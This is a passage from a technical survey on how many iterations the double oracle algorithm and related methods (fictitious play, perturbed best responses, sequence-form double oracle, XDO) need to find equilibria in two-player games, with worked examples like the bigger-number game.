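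In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider every rule that picks the mixture to respond to using only the payoffs in the restricted game. Examples include picking the restricted equilibrium or the uniform average of the population. For any such rule and any $N$, they construct an $N \times N$ game on which the population either never contains an equilibrium or contains one only after all $N$ strategies are in it.

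Their construction adds one strategy at a time, based on the mixtures the rule produces. Each new strategy must be a best response to the current mixture but not to any earlier mixture, and it must beat every earlier strategy. They show that payoffs meeting these conditions exist whenever no strategy already in the population exploits the current mixture too strongly. If one does, the oracle can keep returning old strategies, and the run may get stuck. In a symmetric game, no strategy in the population can exploit the restricted equilibrium, so the construction always forces the double oracle algorithm to add every strategy. The last strategy beats all the others, so the game has an equilibrium in which both players play it. The bigger-number game has the same kind of equilibrium and meets all of these conditions. For example, 2 is a best response to 1 but not to 0, and it beats both.

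The theorem of Zhang, Yang and colleagues covers many more rules than Zhang and Sandholm's, but it concerns payoff tables and does not guarantee that a table with $2^k$ rows comes from a game with few states. The same limit applies to a result by Hazan and Koren in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (2015). They proved that no method relying on best-response oracles is guaranteed to come close to equilibrium on every $N \times N$ table in much less than $\sqrt{N}$ time. For a table with $2^k$ rows, that is about $2^{k/2}$, so every such method is slow on some tables.

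### When every winning margin scores the same

Zhang and Sandholm next looked for a game in which both players see the state. Such games are easier to solve because a program can work backwards from the end, one state at a time. Their example is the *weak bigger-number game*, in which the player with the higher number wins one point, whatever the margin.

Without the bonus for winning by one, the first bit on which the players differ settles the result and ends the game. The only state left in each round is that the players are level so far. Both players can see this, but it gives them no useful information, so a pure strategy is still a list of $k$ bits.

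The price is ties. Against 0, every number from 1 to 7 wins one point, and all seven are best responses. Zhang and Sandholm assume that the choice among them is *adversarial*, meaning that whenever several answers are equally good, the oracle returns whichever one makes the run longest. Here that is the lowest winning number, and the run from (0, 0) goes through the same eight iterations as before. With a random start the expected number is again proportional to $2^k$. (The theorem gives $2^k - 1$ iterations for a random start, but the proof supports only the expected figure, since a random start can fall near the top.)

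If the oracle returned the highest winning number instead, the run from (0, 0) would end at iteration 2. Dziwoki and Horčík (2026), in *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that small random changes to the payoffs before each best response also shorten the run. In the weak game, these changes amount to picking a winning number at random, which on average halves the distance to the top. They proved that the expected number of iterations from the worst start is then at most $1 + 4 \ln n$, or about 84 for $n = 2^{30}$.

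Dziwoki and Horčík also point out that value iteration, the usual planning method, would avoid the problem without any randomness. Suppose he starts with the bit 0. Any string starting with 1 beats him, but value iteration works out the best move in every state, including states that a winning string never reaches. When the players are level, 1 is strictly better than 0 from the round of his last 0 onwards. In earlier rounds where he plays 0, the two moves tie, because she can win now or wait for his last 0. Dziwoki and Horčík say that value iteration returns a string of 1s, which is the highest number and the equilibrium strategy. This is right if it breaks those ties in favour of 1. If it breaks them all in favour of 0, the run is still short. From (000, 000) the algorithm adds 001, 011 and 111, each ending in one more 1 than the last, and with $k$ rounds it stops at iteration $k+1$. The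 lower bound for the weak game is correct, but it depends on an oracle that behaves quite differently from the one a programmer would normally write.

Breaking ties at random has opposite effects in the two games where both players see the state. In the weak bigger-number game, it cuts the number of iterations from about $2^k$ to something proportional to $k$. In the guess-the-string game, it can keep the gap at its maximum for a very long time, whereas breaking ties in favor of old strings would close the gap in about 1/ε iterations.

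### Games shaped like trees

In a tree-shaped game, only one sequence of moves leads to each position. Poker written out in full has this form. The bigger-number games don't, because 1,024 different sequences of bits can lead to the state "level after ten rounds", and giving each sequence its own position would make the game exponentially large. Zhang and Sandholm prove two lower bounds for trees, and both assume unfavourable starting strategies and unfavourable tie-breaking.

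The zero-sum game tree consists of $k$ small games. Chance picks one, both players see which, and each then chooses a bit. The first game is matching pennies, which Player 1 wins if the bits match. In each of the others, Player 2 wins only if Player 1 plays 0 and Player 2 plays 1. Player 1 therefore never has a reason to play 0 in those games, and her equilibrium strategy mixes two plans that differ only in matching pennies. Her average score is $1 - 1/k$.

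The long run with $k = 3$ starts from 111 for her and 000 for him, where the first bit is the move in matching pennies:

| Iteration | She plays | He plays | Her best response | His best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 000 | 000 | 001 |
| 2 | 111 | 001 | 001 | 010 |
| 3 | 111 | 010 | 010 | 011 |
| 4 | 111 | 011 | 011 | any string starting with 0 |

In every row she loses matching pennies and wins the other two games, although some reply would win all three. Her oracle returns the lowest reply that wins all three against his current string, but that reply loses at least one game to his next string. So at the next iteration 111 is still as good as any other strategy she has. The gap stays at $2/k$ until at least iteration $2^{k-1}$.

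The proof requires three conditions to hold at once. His new strings are best responses but gain him nothing, because no string does better against 111 than the one he already has. Her new strings play 0 in games where 1 is never worse. The restricted game also has other equilibria that would lead to a different run. If her first reply were 011, the run could end at iteration 3 for any $k$, because she would then have both plans she needs to mix. The gap of $2/k$ also shrinks as the game grows. With $k = 30$ it is about 0.067, so a user who accepts an error of 0.1 would stop at the first iteration.

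The other tree-shaped game isn't zero-sum, so best responses no longer give upper and lower bounds on its value, and the restricted game can be hard to solve. In this *incrementing game*, a player whose number is exactly one above the opponent's earns a small prize, and the opponent loses more than the prize. Equal numbers score 0 for both, and in every other case both players lose. When both populations contain the numbers 0 to $t$, one equilibrium is for both players to name $t$, and the only best response to $t$ is $t+1$. Zhang and Sandholm assume that both players start at 0 and that the solver always returns this equilibrium, even when others exist. Under these assumptions, the run again goes through every number in order.

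This game can be turned into a tree with few positions because adding one to a binary number changes only the 1s at its end and the 0 in front of them, as when 0111 becomes 1000. Each player first announces the run of identical bits at the end of their number, which has only $2k$ possibilities. These announcements are enough to tell which player's number could be one higher. Chance then picks one of the remaining bit positions, both players see which, and each plays the bit that their number has there. If the bits disagree, both lose. Since any of these positions may come up, a complete plan must include a bit for each, so it is still a $k$-bit number. The prize has to be small for this single random check to deter mismatched numbers, so it is $1/(2k)$, and the bound holds only for ε below $1/k$.

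### The five results together

In all five games the number of iterations is exponential in $k$, under these conditions:

| Game | Type | Strategies per player in the smallest equilibrium | Assumed start | Assumed ties | Holds for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess-the-string | zero-sum, both see the state | $2^k$ | any | any | an exponentially small number |
| Bigger-number | zero-sum, state hidden | 1 | random | any | a constant |
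| Weak bigger-number | zero-sum, both see the state | 1 | random | adversarial best responses | a constant |
| Incrementing | not zero-sum, tree, state partly hidden | 1 | adversarial | adversarial restricted equilibria | about $1/k$ |
| $k$ separate games | zero-sum, tree, both see the state | 2 | adversarial | adversarial best responses and restricted equilibria | about $1/k$ |

The bigger-number game gives by far the strongest result, because it does not depend on adversarial tie-breaking or a special starting point, and the game's equilibrium is as small as possible. The results for trees and for games where both players see the state are weaker. They show that a short run can't be guaranteed under every tie-breaking rule, but a sensible rule might still avoid the long runs.

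Zhang and Sandholm tested how much their results depend on adding responses that gain nothing. In their *α-double oracle*, a best response joins the population only if it improves the player's payoff by at least α, where 0 < α ≤ ε. If neither player's response qualifies, neither player could gain as much as ε, so the run can stop with an ε-equilibrium.

The change breaks the result for the $k$ separate games, whatever positive value α has. His replies to 111 gain nothing, so the algorithm would reject 001 at the first iteration and the long run would never start. The other four results still hold. In both bigger-number games and the incrementing game, when the players start level, every new number gains the full amount available at that point. In the guess-the-string game, the picker's new string gains $2/t$ and the guesser's reply gains 2. The rule also helps with approximate answers in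 this game, because it rejects the unused strings that would have kept the picker one ahead, so the run again takes about 1/ε iterations.

### What is still open

Zhang and Sandholm ask whether some tree-shaped game requires exponentially many iterations when any one of the adversarial assumptions is removed. They also ask whether a game in which both players see the state can require exponentially many iterations without adversarial best responses, and whether a simple change such as α-double oracle guarantees a polynomial number of iterations on zero-sum trees.

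The guess-the-string game partly answers the question about games where both players see the state, if breaking ties at random counts as "not adversarial". With thirty rounds and random ties, there is at least an even chance that the gap is still 2 after 32,000 iterations, and with $k$ rounds this number of iterations grows like $2^{k/2}$. But every exact equilibrium of that game uses all the strings, and the algorithm reaches an approximate equilibrium quickly if it breaks ties in favor of old strings. A game with a small equilibrium on which the algorithm is slow under every tie-breaking rule would be a much better answer.

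Mathematicians have already moved from slow examples that rely on adversarial tie-breaking to slow examples without ties for *fictitious play*, an older method in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the average of the opponent's past plays. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the method's gap after $t$ steps is at most proportional to $t^{-1/2}$. Daskalakis and Pan refuted this in 2014 with an $n \times n$ table that has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, which is the guess-the-string game up to a rescaling of the payoffs. The gap shrank only like $t^{-1/n}$, but their tie-breaking rule was adversarial and changed over time. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono showed in 2021 that with one fixed order for breaking ties, fictitious play reaches Karlin's rate on every diagonal table.

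*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) showed that fictitious play can converge more slowly than Karlin's rate even without adversarial tie-breaking. Wang built a 10 × 10 game from three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors and one extra strategy. In this game, fictitious play meets no ties after the first step, and the gap shrinks no faster than $t^{-1/3}$. Reaching a gap of ε therefore takes at least on the order of $1/ε^3$ steps, compared with $1/ε^2$ at Karlin's rate.

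No similar replacement seems to have appeared for the tree-shaped games in Zhang and Sandholm's table. Dziwoki and Horčík still cite Zhang and Sandholm's paper for the exponential lower bounds on the double oracle algorithm. They change the oracle and prove that the altered algorithm is fast on the two bigger-number games, but this doesn't settle the questions about the original algorithm.

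## Proofs that a different algorithm can finish the same games quickly

In three of Zhang and Sandholm's four zero-sum games, both players see the state, so a program can solve the game by working backwards from the last round. A thirty-round weak bigger-number game takes only thirty tables of four cells each, one for each round in which the players could still be tied. In the guess-the-string game, the best play for both players in every round is to toss a fair coin, so one sentence can describe an equilibrium that mixes a billion strings.

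The long runs on these three games come from the algorithm. But working backwards requires going through every state, and people use the double oracle algorithm when there are too many states for that and they can only compute best responses. It is more useful to compare the algorithm with other methods that rely on best responses.

### Every game has a small approximate solution

In any two-player zero-sum game with $m$ actions, the players have approximately optimal strategies that mix only on the order of $\log m$ actions. Althöfer showed this, according to *Small Support Equilibria in Large Games* (2013). Lipton and Young also proved it, using random sampling, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* (1994).

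Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has $c$ pure strategies. A player draws $k$ pure strategies independently from her optimal mixed strategy and plays each draw with probability $1/k$. Against any one opposing strategy, the chance that this sample does worse than the optimal strategy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. Once $k$ exceeds $\ln(c)/(2\varepsilon^2)$, the expected number of opposing strategies against which the sample does that much worse is below one. Some sample must therefore do no more than $\varepsilon$ worse against every opposing strategy, so it is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal.

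With ε = 0.1, this comes to 347 draws against 1,024 strategies and 1,040 draws against $2^{30}$. Each doubling of the number of strategies adds about 35 draws. But the proof doesn't give a way to find the sample, because the draws come from the optimal strategy, which is what the user wants to compute.

Klein and Young, in *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms*, proved that some games need this many iterations. They showed that in a table of random 0s and 1s, with high probability, every near-optimal strategy mixes on the order of $\log m/\varepsilon^2$ pure strategies, as long as ε is not too small for the size of the table. A method that adds one pure strategy per iteration needs at least that many iterations on such a table. They derive the bound for a class of methods that includes Benders' decomposition, from which McMahan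 and colleagues developed the double oracle algorithm, but the same argument covers the double oracle algorithm. No method that adds one pure strategy per iteration can therefore guarantee fewer than about $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ iterations on every game with $n$ strategies per player.

### What best responses alone can guarantee

Hazan and Koren's $\sqrt{N}$ lower bound in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* shows that exact best responses cannot, in general, close the large gap between $\log n$ and $n$.

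The game's $N = 2^d$ strategies are the corners of a $d$-dimensional cube, and each corner has a height that is not given to the method in advance. Two corners are neighbours if they differ in one bit. Only one corner, the peak, is higher than all its neighbours, so walking uphill always ends there. Each player names a corner and the higher one wins. If both name the peak, the payoff is 1/4 or 3/4, depending on whether the peak's height is even or odd. That payoff is also the value of the game, so any method that computes the value with an error below 1/4 must determine whether the peak's height is even or odd.

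If a mixture leaves out the peak, any corner higher than everything in the mixture wins for certain, so there can be many best responses. Hazan and Koren's oracle looks only at the corners in the mixture and their neighbours and returns the highest, so a best response is a single step uphill. Aldous had studied this search problem in 1983, and Aaronson later improved his result, showing that on some landscapes even a randomized method must check about $2^{d/2}/d^2$ heights to learn whether the peak is even or odd. Naming one strategy to an oracle reveals at most $d + 1$ heights, so the method must name at least about $\sqrt{N}/\log^3 N$ strategies.

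This game is nearly the weak bigger-number game with the numbers shuffled, and the proof has the same weakness. If the oracle picked a winning corner at random, each response would on average halve the number of corners still above it.

The bound is also on the number of strategies a method names, rather than the number of oracle calls. Dziwoki and Horčík quote it as a bound on iterations, which is right for methods that mix only strategies an oracle has already returned, such as the double oracle algorithm. A method that can name other strategies could call the oracle for a best response to the uniform mixture of all $N$ corners. The peak is in that mixture, so the oracle would return it on the first call. Writing out the mixture takes $N$ steps, so the time bound still holds.

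In a compactly described game, though, a mixture of all strategies can have a short description. In the bigger-number game, a player who tosses a fair coin for each bit picks each of the $2^k$ numbers with equal probability, and the only best response is the highest number. If both players start with this mixture instead of a fixed number, the double oracle algorithm stops at iteration 2 for every $k$. Zhang and Sandholm exclude this start in a footnote, which specifies that their random start is a pure strategy drawn at random, and their strongest lower bound depends on that choice.

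Hazan and Koren also gave a method that nearly matches their bound. The bigger-number game illustrates its main idea. Suppose $n = 2^{30}$ and both players start with the same $2^{15}$ numbers, drawn at random. The highest of these is on average about $2^{15}$ below the top number, so the double oracle algorithm reaches the top in about 33,000 iterations. If each player instead starts with a single random number, it takes more than 350 million iterations on average.

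Most games have no such ranking, so the full method is more complicated. One learning procedure keeps weights on a random sample of about $\sqrt{N}$ strategies, another keeps weights on recent best responses, and a third shifts weight between the two. The method reaches an ε-equilibrium in time proportional to $\sqrt{N}/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The constants in the proof are so large that, for ε = 0.1, the guaranteed number of rounds is below $N$ only when $N$ is above roughly $10^{20}$.

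### Adding noise to the best response

Dziwoki and Horčík instead changed the oracle to return a *perturbed best response*. The new oracle adds an independent random number to the expected payoff of every pure strategy and returns the strategy with the largest total. They used it in both fictitious play and double oracle.

In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past plays, and the algorithm returns the pair of averages. Unlike double oracle, it never solves a restricted game, so each past play keeps the same weight. It is no faster than double oracle on the bigger-number game, because an average of past plays is still a mixture, and the players still climb one number at a time.

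Dziwoki and Horčík proved that with the right noise, fictitious play reaches an ε-equilibrium of any game in an expected number of steps of order $\log n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the larger number of pure strategies and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. They draw the noise from the Gumbel distribution, which has a convenient property: the chance of returning a strategy is then proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the strategy's total payoff against all the opponent's past plays and β is the size of the noise. Choosing plays with these probabilities is a well-known learning rule with a guarantee. After $T$ steps, with probability at least 3/4, a player's total is at most

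$$\sqrt{T}\left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln n}{2}}\right)$$

below what the best single strategy would have earned against the same opposing plays.

Adding the two players' shortfalls and dividing by $T$ gives the gap between the upper and lower bounds for the averaged strategies, which is at most $(2 + \sqrt{2 \ln n})/\sqrt{T}$. Setting this equal to ε gives the number of steps needed. Both guarantees hold at least half the time, so the method needs at most two runs on average. With ε = 0.1, a run takes about 3,300 steps for $n$ = 1,024 and about 7,100 for $n = 2^{30}$. Going through all the strategies one by one would take fewer steps in the smaller game but far more in the larger one.

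This doesn't contradict Hazan and Koren, because the noisy oracle does more work. On a written-out table it has to draw a random number for every pure strategy, so each of the 7,100 steps would go through a billion strategies. In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) call an oracle "pure" if it returns an exact best response and "smooth" if it adds noise before choosing. With a smooth oracle, an older learning method called follow-the-perturbed-leader needs one call per round and a number of rounds that grows only with $\log N$. The paper's analysis counts each smooth call as one unit of time, which is reasonable only if the game has some structure that makes noise quick to add.

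*Stochastic double oracle* uses the noisy responses only to expand the populations. The upper and lower bounds still come from exact best responses, so the stopping test is as reliable as before, but each iteration makes four oracle calls instead of the ordinary algorithm's two. A noisy response can be one that the player already has, even when the gap is positive. This removes the guarantee that some population grows at every iteration, so the limit of $n + m - 1$ iterations no longer holds.

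In the weak bigger-number game, noise between −1/2 and 1/2 is too small to make a losing number look better than a winning one, so it only breaks ties at random. The proof tracks how far each player's highest number is from the top. If her highest number is below his, he wins the restricted game with any of his numbers above all of hers. Her next response is a random number above the one he plays, and on average it leaves her at most half as far from the top as he was. His own response may not bring him any closer, because she loses whatever she plays and her equilibrium strategy can be any of her numbers. After two iterations, both players have had a useful response, and the larger of the two distances has halved on average. This gives Dziwoki and Horčík's bound of $1 + 4 \ln n$ expected iterations. For $n$ = 1,024 the bound is about 29, compared with up to 1,024 iterations when ties are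 broken adversarially.

The ordinary bigger-number game needs more noise. Against a number $m$, the best response $m + 1$ earns one point more than any higher number, so with noise between −1/2 and 1/2 the oracle would always return $m + 1$ and the climb would continue as before. With noise between −1 and 1, it returns $m + 1$ slightly more than half the time and otherwise a random higher number. Each response then removes at least a quarter of the remaining distance on average, so the expected number of iterations is again of order $\log n$. The right amount of noise depends on the game's payoffs, which a user may not know in advance.

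Dziwoki and Horčík have no bound for stochastic double oracle beyond these two games. They leave open whether it reaches an ε-equilibrium of every game in expected $O(\log n)$ iterations. By Klein and Young's result, that would be the best possible order for a fixed ε.

### Tests on other games

They also ran both algorithms on games not designed to be slow. They set ε = 0.1, repeated each randomised method ten times and used the worst possible starting strategies. For fictitious play they used the two bigger-number games, random tables and Morra with up to $f$ fingers, which has $f^2$ strategies per player. They included anticipatory fictitious play, a 2023 variant by Cloud, Wang and Kerr that calls the oracle four times per iteration.

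On the bigger-number games, the number of steps for both noise-free methods grew in proportion to $n$, and adding noise removed that growth. In Morra with many fingers, only the noisy versions found an approximate equilibrium quickly. But on random tables, the noise-free anticipatory variant was the fastest of the four methods.

The results for double oracle were similar. Noise reduced the number of iterations on both bigger-number games, on Morra, and on Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides units among five battlefields. On random games it didn't help, and too much noise made the runs longer. Dziwoki and Horčík suggest that best responses in a random game are already close to random, so extra randomness adds little. Klein and Young's tables point to another reason. In some random games, every near-optimal strategy mixes many pure strategies, so no choice of responses can make the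 run very short.

These tests are somewhat biased in favour of noise, because Dziwoki and Horčík's exact oracle always broke ties towards the strategy with the lowest index, which is the slowest possible rule in the weak bigger-number game. Part of the gain on Morra and Blotto could come from random tie-breaking, which doesn't require noise.

They then tested noise that an oracle can add without going through every strategy. In the weak bigger-number game with $k$ rounds, either player can win in any round or the game can end in a draw, so there are only $2k + 1$ outcomes. A thirty-round game has 61, and changing their scores takes almost no computation. An ordinary planner can then find a best response in the changed game. In simulations on the written-out tables, this method took more iterations than adding separate noise to every strategy, but far fewer than $n$.

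The last test was a route-planning game on a square grid. One player picks a path from start to finish, and the other picks one edge and multiplies its weight by ten. The algorithm adds noise to the weight of each edge, then runs a shortest-path search. This also reduced the number of iterations as the grids grew. A planner could use this form of noise on maps like McMahan's, although the test covers only one kind of map and one kind of opponent.

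### Responding to a different mixture

Zhang, Yang and colleagues kept the exact oracle and asked whether responding to some other mixture of the population would shorten the run. As the previous section described, every rule that picks the mixture from restricted-game payoffs alone has an $N \times N$ game on which it fails or ends up adding every strategy. They also proved that the same can happen on a game with an easy way out. For any such rule and any odd number $S$ up to $N$, they construct a game whose equilibrium mixes $S$ strategies and on which the rule behaves just as badly, but another rule finishes within $S + 2$ iterations. ($S$ is odd because symmetric zero-sum games without special coincidences in their payoffs have equilibria of odd size.)

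When $S = 1$, the construction starts with three strategies and adds the rest one at a time, each designed to keep the slow rule going. It also maintains one mixture of the first three, the shortcut, and ensures that no new strategy exploits it too strongly. The last strategy, which is the equilibrium, is the only best response to the shortcut. The fast rule collects the second and third strategies in two iterations and then responds to the shortcut, which adds the equilibrium strategy. For larger $S$, the construction replaces the last strategy with $S$ near-copies that have a mixed equilibrium among themselves. Each is the only best response to a slightly different mixture of the first three, so collecting them takes $S$ more iterations.

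The fast rule needs the full game because the three-by-three restricted game doesn't contain enough information to identify the shortcut. That mixture is special because of how it performs against a strategy that neither player has yet. Zhang, Yang and colleagues could compute it because they had written the whole table, and anyone with the whole table could solve for the equilibrium directly. The theorem therefore proves that a short path of best responses exists in these games, but gives no practical way to find it.

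The bigger-number game has no such path. A run from (0, 0) climbs at most one number per iteration, so it needs $n - 1$ steps up whichever mixture a rule picks, even if the rule uses the full table. Changing the mixture helps on Zhang, Yang and colleagues' games, but on Zhang and Sandholm's strongest example only a different oracle or starting population helps.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues' practical method looks for shortcuts by trial. In the *exploration* phase, it computes a best response to the restricted equilibrium and to each of $K - 1$ random mixtures of the population. In the *selection* phase, it chooses the response whose addition would give the population the lowest *population exploitability*, which is the lowest exploitability in the full game that any mixture of the population can achieve. The method adds this response and a best response to the least exploitable mixture of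 the enlarged population. They count this as two iterations because it adds two strategies.

With exact oracles, the method still reaches an equilibrium of every finite zero-sum game, provided that ties go to the response to the restricted equilibrium. It can also be fast on games designed to defeat a given rule. For any rule and any odd $S$, one of these games has an expected number of iterations of at most

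$$2 + \frac{2S}{1 - (1-c)^{K-1}},$$

or $N - 1$ if that is smaller. Here $c$ is a lower bound on the chance that a random mixture has a particular missing equilibrium strategy as its only best response. As $K$ grows, the bound approaches $2 + 2S$, which is four iterations when the equilibrium is a single strategy.

With $S = 1$ and $K = 16$, the bound rises from about 4.5 iterations when $c$ is 0.1 to about 1,300 when $c$ is 0.0001. The theorem gives no minimum for $c$, and the same $c$ has to work for every population the run might pass through, including large ones in which random mixtures could easily miss a small target. Each round also takes far more work than an ordinary iteration, because it needs $K$ best responses and then $K$ scores, each of which requires solving a game in which the opponent may use any strategy. On the bigger-number game the extra work doesn't help, because the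 two strategies added in a round can each be only one step higher than the last.

### Structure that exact best responses can use

The $\sqrt{N}$ bound applies to tables with no structure. In some kinds of game, exact best responses are enough to finish quickly. Buzaglo and colleagues study the *hidden game*, which generalizes the example with a thousand useless strategies. In this game, a player has an unknown set of $r$ strategies, each of which earns more than any strategy outside the set, whatever the opponent does. Every best response is therefore in the hidden set. Their example is a debate between AI systems, in which only a tiny fraction of all possible sentences are relevant arguments. If both players have a hidden set, the double oracle algorithm adds at most $r$ strategies for each and stops within $2r + 1$ iterations, however large $N$ is.

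More commonly, a pure strategy affects the payoff only through relatively few numbers. If a map has 1,000 links between squares, a robot may have an astronomical number of routes, but the expected cost of any mixture of them is a weighted sum of 1,000 numbers, the probabilities of using each link. The possible lists of probabilities form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners are the pure routes. A best response is a corner that minimises a linear cost.

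The *ellipsoid method* can solve such a game with a number of best responses that grows polynomially with the number of coordinates, not with the number of routes. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains a solution and tests the centre. If the centre isn't a solution, the opponent's best response to it gives an inequality that the centre violates. The method then discards the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side and fits a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. It also has to check that the centre lies inside the polytope, which it can do with further calls to the player's own oracle. Klein and Young state that the ellipsoid method reduces quadratic optimisation over a convex set to polynomially many linear optimisations over that set, and that the polynomial is "quite large". Finding an equilibrium over two polytopes is a linear problem, so the same reduction covers it. Hazan and Koren note that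 learning methods can also run in time polynomial in $\log N$ when payoffs are linear in this way.

The ellipsoid method does not help with the bigger-number game. Subtracting each row of its table from the next gives $n - 1$ rows. All but the first contain −1, 2, 2, −1 in consecutive cells and zeros elsewhere, except that the last row lacks the final −1 because the table ends there. The nonzero cells in each of these $n - 2$ rows start one cell further to the right than in the row before, so the rows are linearly independent. The table therefore has rank at least $n - 2$, and any description of the payoffs by linear coordinates needs about $2^k$ of them.

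In the zero-sum tree with $k$ separate games, by contrast, $k$ coordinates per player are enough, because each player's plan matters only through its $k$ bits and the payoff is an average over the $k$ games. The ellipsoid method needs polynomially many best responses on this game, whereas the double oracle algorithm can take more than $2^{k-1}$ iterations if ties are broken unfavorably. Every tree-shaped game in which players remember their own moves has a similarly short list of coordinates, one for each sequence of a player's own moves. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel's 1994 linear program uses these coordinates to solve the game without any best responses.

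## Variants for games with many decisions in sequence

Two groups of researchers have changed the double oracle algorithm so that the restricted game grows by sequences of moves or single moves instead of complete plans. Their versions have much better guarantees on the number of iterations in sequential games. However, each iteration solves a larger restricted game, so a run with fewer iterations can still take more computation.

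### Mixing plans at the root

When the plain algorithm runs on a sequential game, a player who mixes strategies picks one complete plan at random before the game starts and follows it to the end. This is called mixing at the root of the game tree. She could instead randomise separately at each information state. By Kuhn's theorem of 1953, either method can reproduce the other's outcomes if players remember their own moves, but a strategy mixed at the root may take many more numbers to specify.

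Suppose chance picks one of $m$ small games, both players see which, and each chooses a bit. If the bits match, the column player pays the row player an amount that depends on the game and the bit. If they differ, nobody pays. In one of these games, the payment is 5 if both choose 1 and 1.25 if both choose 0. In equilibrium both players choose 1 with probability 0.2, because the expected payment is then 1 whichever bit either player chooses. Games with a different ratio between the two payments have different equilibrium probabilities.

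In three such games with equilibrium probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, a player who randomises at each information state needs only those three numbers. A player who mixes plans can use 111 with probability 0.2, 011 with probability 0.3, 001 with probability 0.1 and 000 with probability 0.4. No three of the eight plans would be enough. A mixture of $t$ plans has only $t-1$ free weights, so with $m$ games, almost every choice of probabilities requires at least $m+1$ plans. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues proved more generally in *XDO* (2021) that with $n$ moves in each game, the plain algorithm must collect at least $m(n-1)+1$ plans for some payoffs.

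That is still only linear growth, but the algorithm does not search for a good set of $m+1$ plans. Each best response sets a bit in all $m$ games, and a plan that corrects the balance in one game can upset it in another. The only general guarantee is that the algorithm stops by the time both players have all $2^m$ of their plans. On tree-shaped games like this one, the exponential lower bounds of Zhang and Sandholm require adversarial tie-breaking, so an exponential run is possible but may not be typical.

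McAleer and colleagues tested a small game in which player 1 picks one of two rock-paper-scissors games, both players see the choice, and they play it. Player 1 has six plans and player 2 has nine, because each of player 2's plans must include a throw for each game. Player 2 could play optimally with three of them, by picking a throw at random and using it in both games. From random starting populations, the plain algorithm with exact best responses still ended up with all nine of player 2's plans in 122 of 150 runs, and all six of player 1's plans in every run.

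### Adding sequences of moves

The *sequence-form double oracle* algorithm of Bošanský and colleagues collects sequences instead of plans. A sequence is the ordered list of moves that one player makes on the way to some point in the game. A player has one sequence for each move at each information state, plus the empty sequence, so the number of sequences grows with the size of the tree, not exponentially in it.

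The rest of the loop is the same. The algorithm solves the restricted game with Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel's linear program, searches the full tree for best responses, and adds the sequences from those responses to the restricted game.

Sequences, unlike complete plans, don't always specify a move at every information state, so the algorithm gives each player a default move, such as the first legal one, for states outside the restricted game. A branch of the restricted game can also stop before the game ends, at a position where the player to move has no permitted move yet. The algorithm treats this position as a temporary end of the game and scores it as what that player would get by following the default while the opponent responds as well as possible.

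If the temporary score is too high, the algorithm can stop at a wrong answer. Suppose the default move at such a position leads to −2 for the player to move and the only alternative leads to −3, so the position is worth −2 to her. If the algorithm scored it as 0, it would overrate the branch, and no best response would ever add either move. A score that is too low causes no such error, because a better continuation is then a profitable best response.

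Bošanský and colleagues prove that the algorithm ends at an exact equilibrium after finitely many iterations. Their argument also shows that if both players respond in every iteration, the number of iterations cannot exceed roughly the number of sequences in the game, because each iteration except the last adds at least one sequence.

They tested it on a patrol game, phantom tic-tac-toe and an enlarged version of Leduc hold'em. In the patrol game, an evader crosses a small graph while two defending units look for her and for the tracks she leaves. In phantom tic-tac-toe, players cannot see each other's marks. For one instance of each game, the table compares the algorithm with solving the linear program for the whole game. The algorithm computed best responses for both players in every iteration, and each method could use up to 10 GB of memory.

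| Game | Whole-game program | Iterations | Time | Sequences in final restricted game (player 1, player 2) | Time spent solving restricted games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, 7 turns | 352 s | 187 | 82 s | 17.2%, 0.26% | 9% |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | out of memory | 335 | 21,197 s | 0.60%, 0.23% | 12% |
| Enlarged Leduc | 278 s | 152 | 235 s | 1.81%, 1.83% | 64% |

The poker game took the fewest iterations but almost three times as long as the patrol game. An average iteration lasted about 0.4 seconds in the patrol game, 1.5 seconds in poker and 63 seconds in phantom tic-tac-toe. In the patrol game and phantom tic-tac-toe, most of the time was spent searching the tree for best responses. In poker, most of it was spent on the restricted game, which had nearly 7,000 sequences per player by the end.

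The iteration count also depends on how one defines an iteration. Bošanský and colleagues tried a version that computes a best response for only one player at a time, choosing the player whose bound on the game's value is further from the restricted game's value. In the patrol game, this version took 209 iterations instead of 187, but it computed 209 best responses instead of 374, and the time fell from 82 seconds to 21. In phantom tic-tac-toe, the count rose from 335 iterations to 591, while the time fell by about a sixth.

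The double oracle versions mainly saved memory. Solving the whole linear program was faster on some smaller poker games, but it ran out of memory as the games grew, while the double oracle versions still finished. A small support did not guarantee a fast run. Bošanský and colleagues enlarged the poker game by allowing either more raises or more bet sizes. Both changes reduced the share of sequences in the equilibrium's support to about 2.5 percent, yet the algorithm performed much better with extra raises. They conjecture that it does better on long games because one best response then adds several moves in a row, whereas a position with many alternatives needs a separate iteration for each.

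### Adding moves at every information state

McAleer and colleagues' *extensive-form double oracle* algorithm, or XDO, collects complete plans. At each information state, it lets a player mix any of the moves that her collected plans make there, instead of mixing whole plans at the root. In the example with three games, mixing the plans 000 and 111 at the root gives the same probability of a 1 in every game. XDO lets her choose each probability separately, so these two plans are enough to play the equilibrium exactly.

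XDO solves the restricted game approximately, usually with *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR). CFR goes through the game tree many times and, at each information state, shifts probability towards moves that would have earned more in earlier rounds. Its average strategy approaches an equilibrium. The rest of XDO works like the plain algorithm, and the loop stops when neither best response gains more than ε. If the oracles are also inexact, with errors of up to δ, the final pair of strategies is an (ε + δ)-equilibrium.

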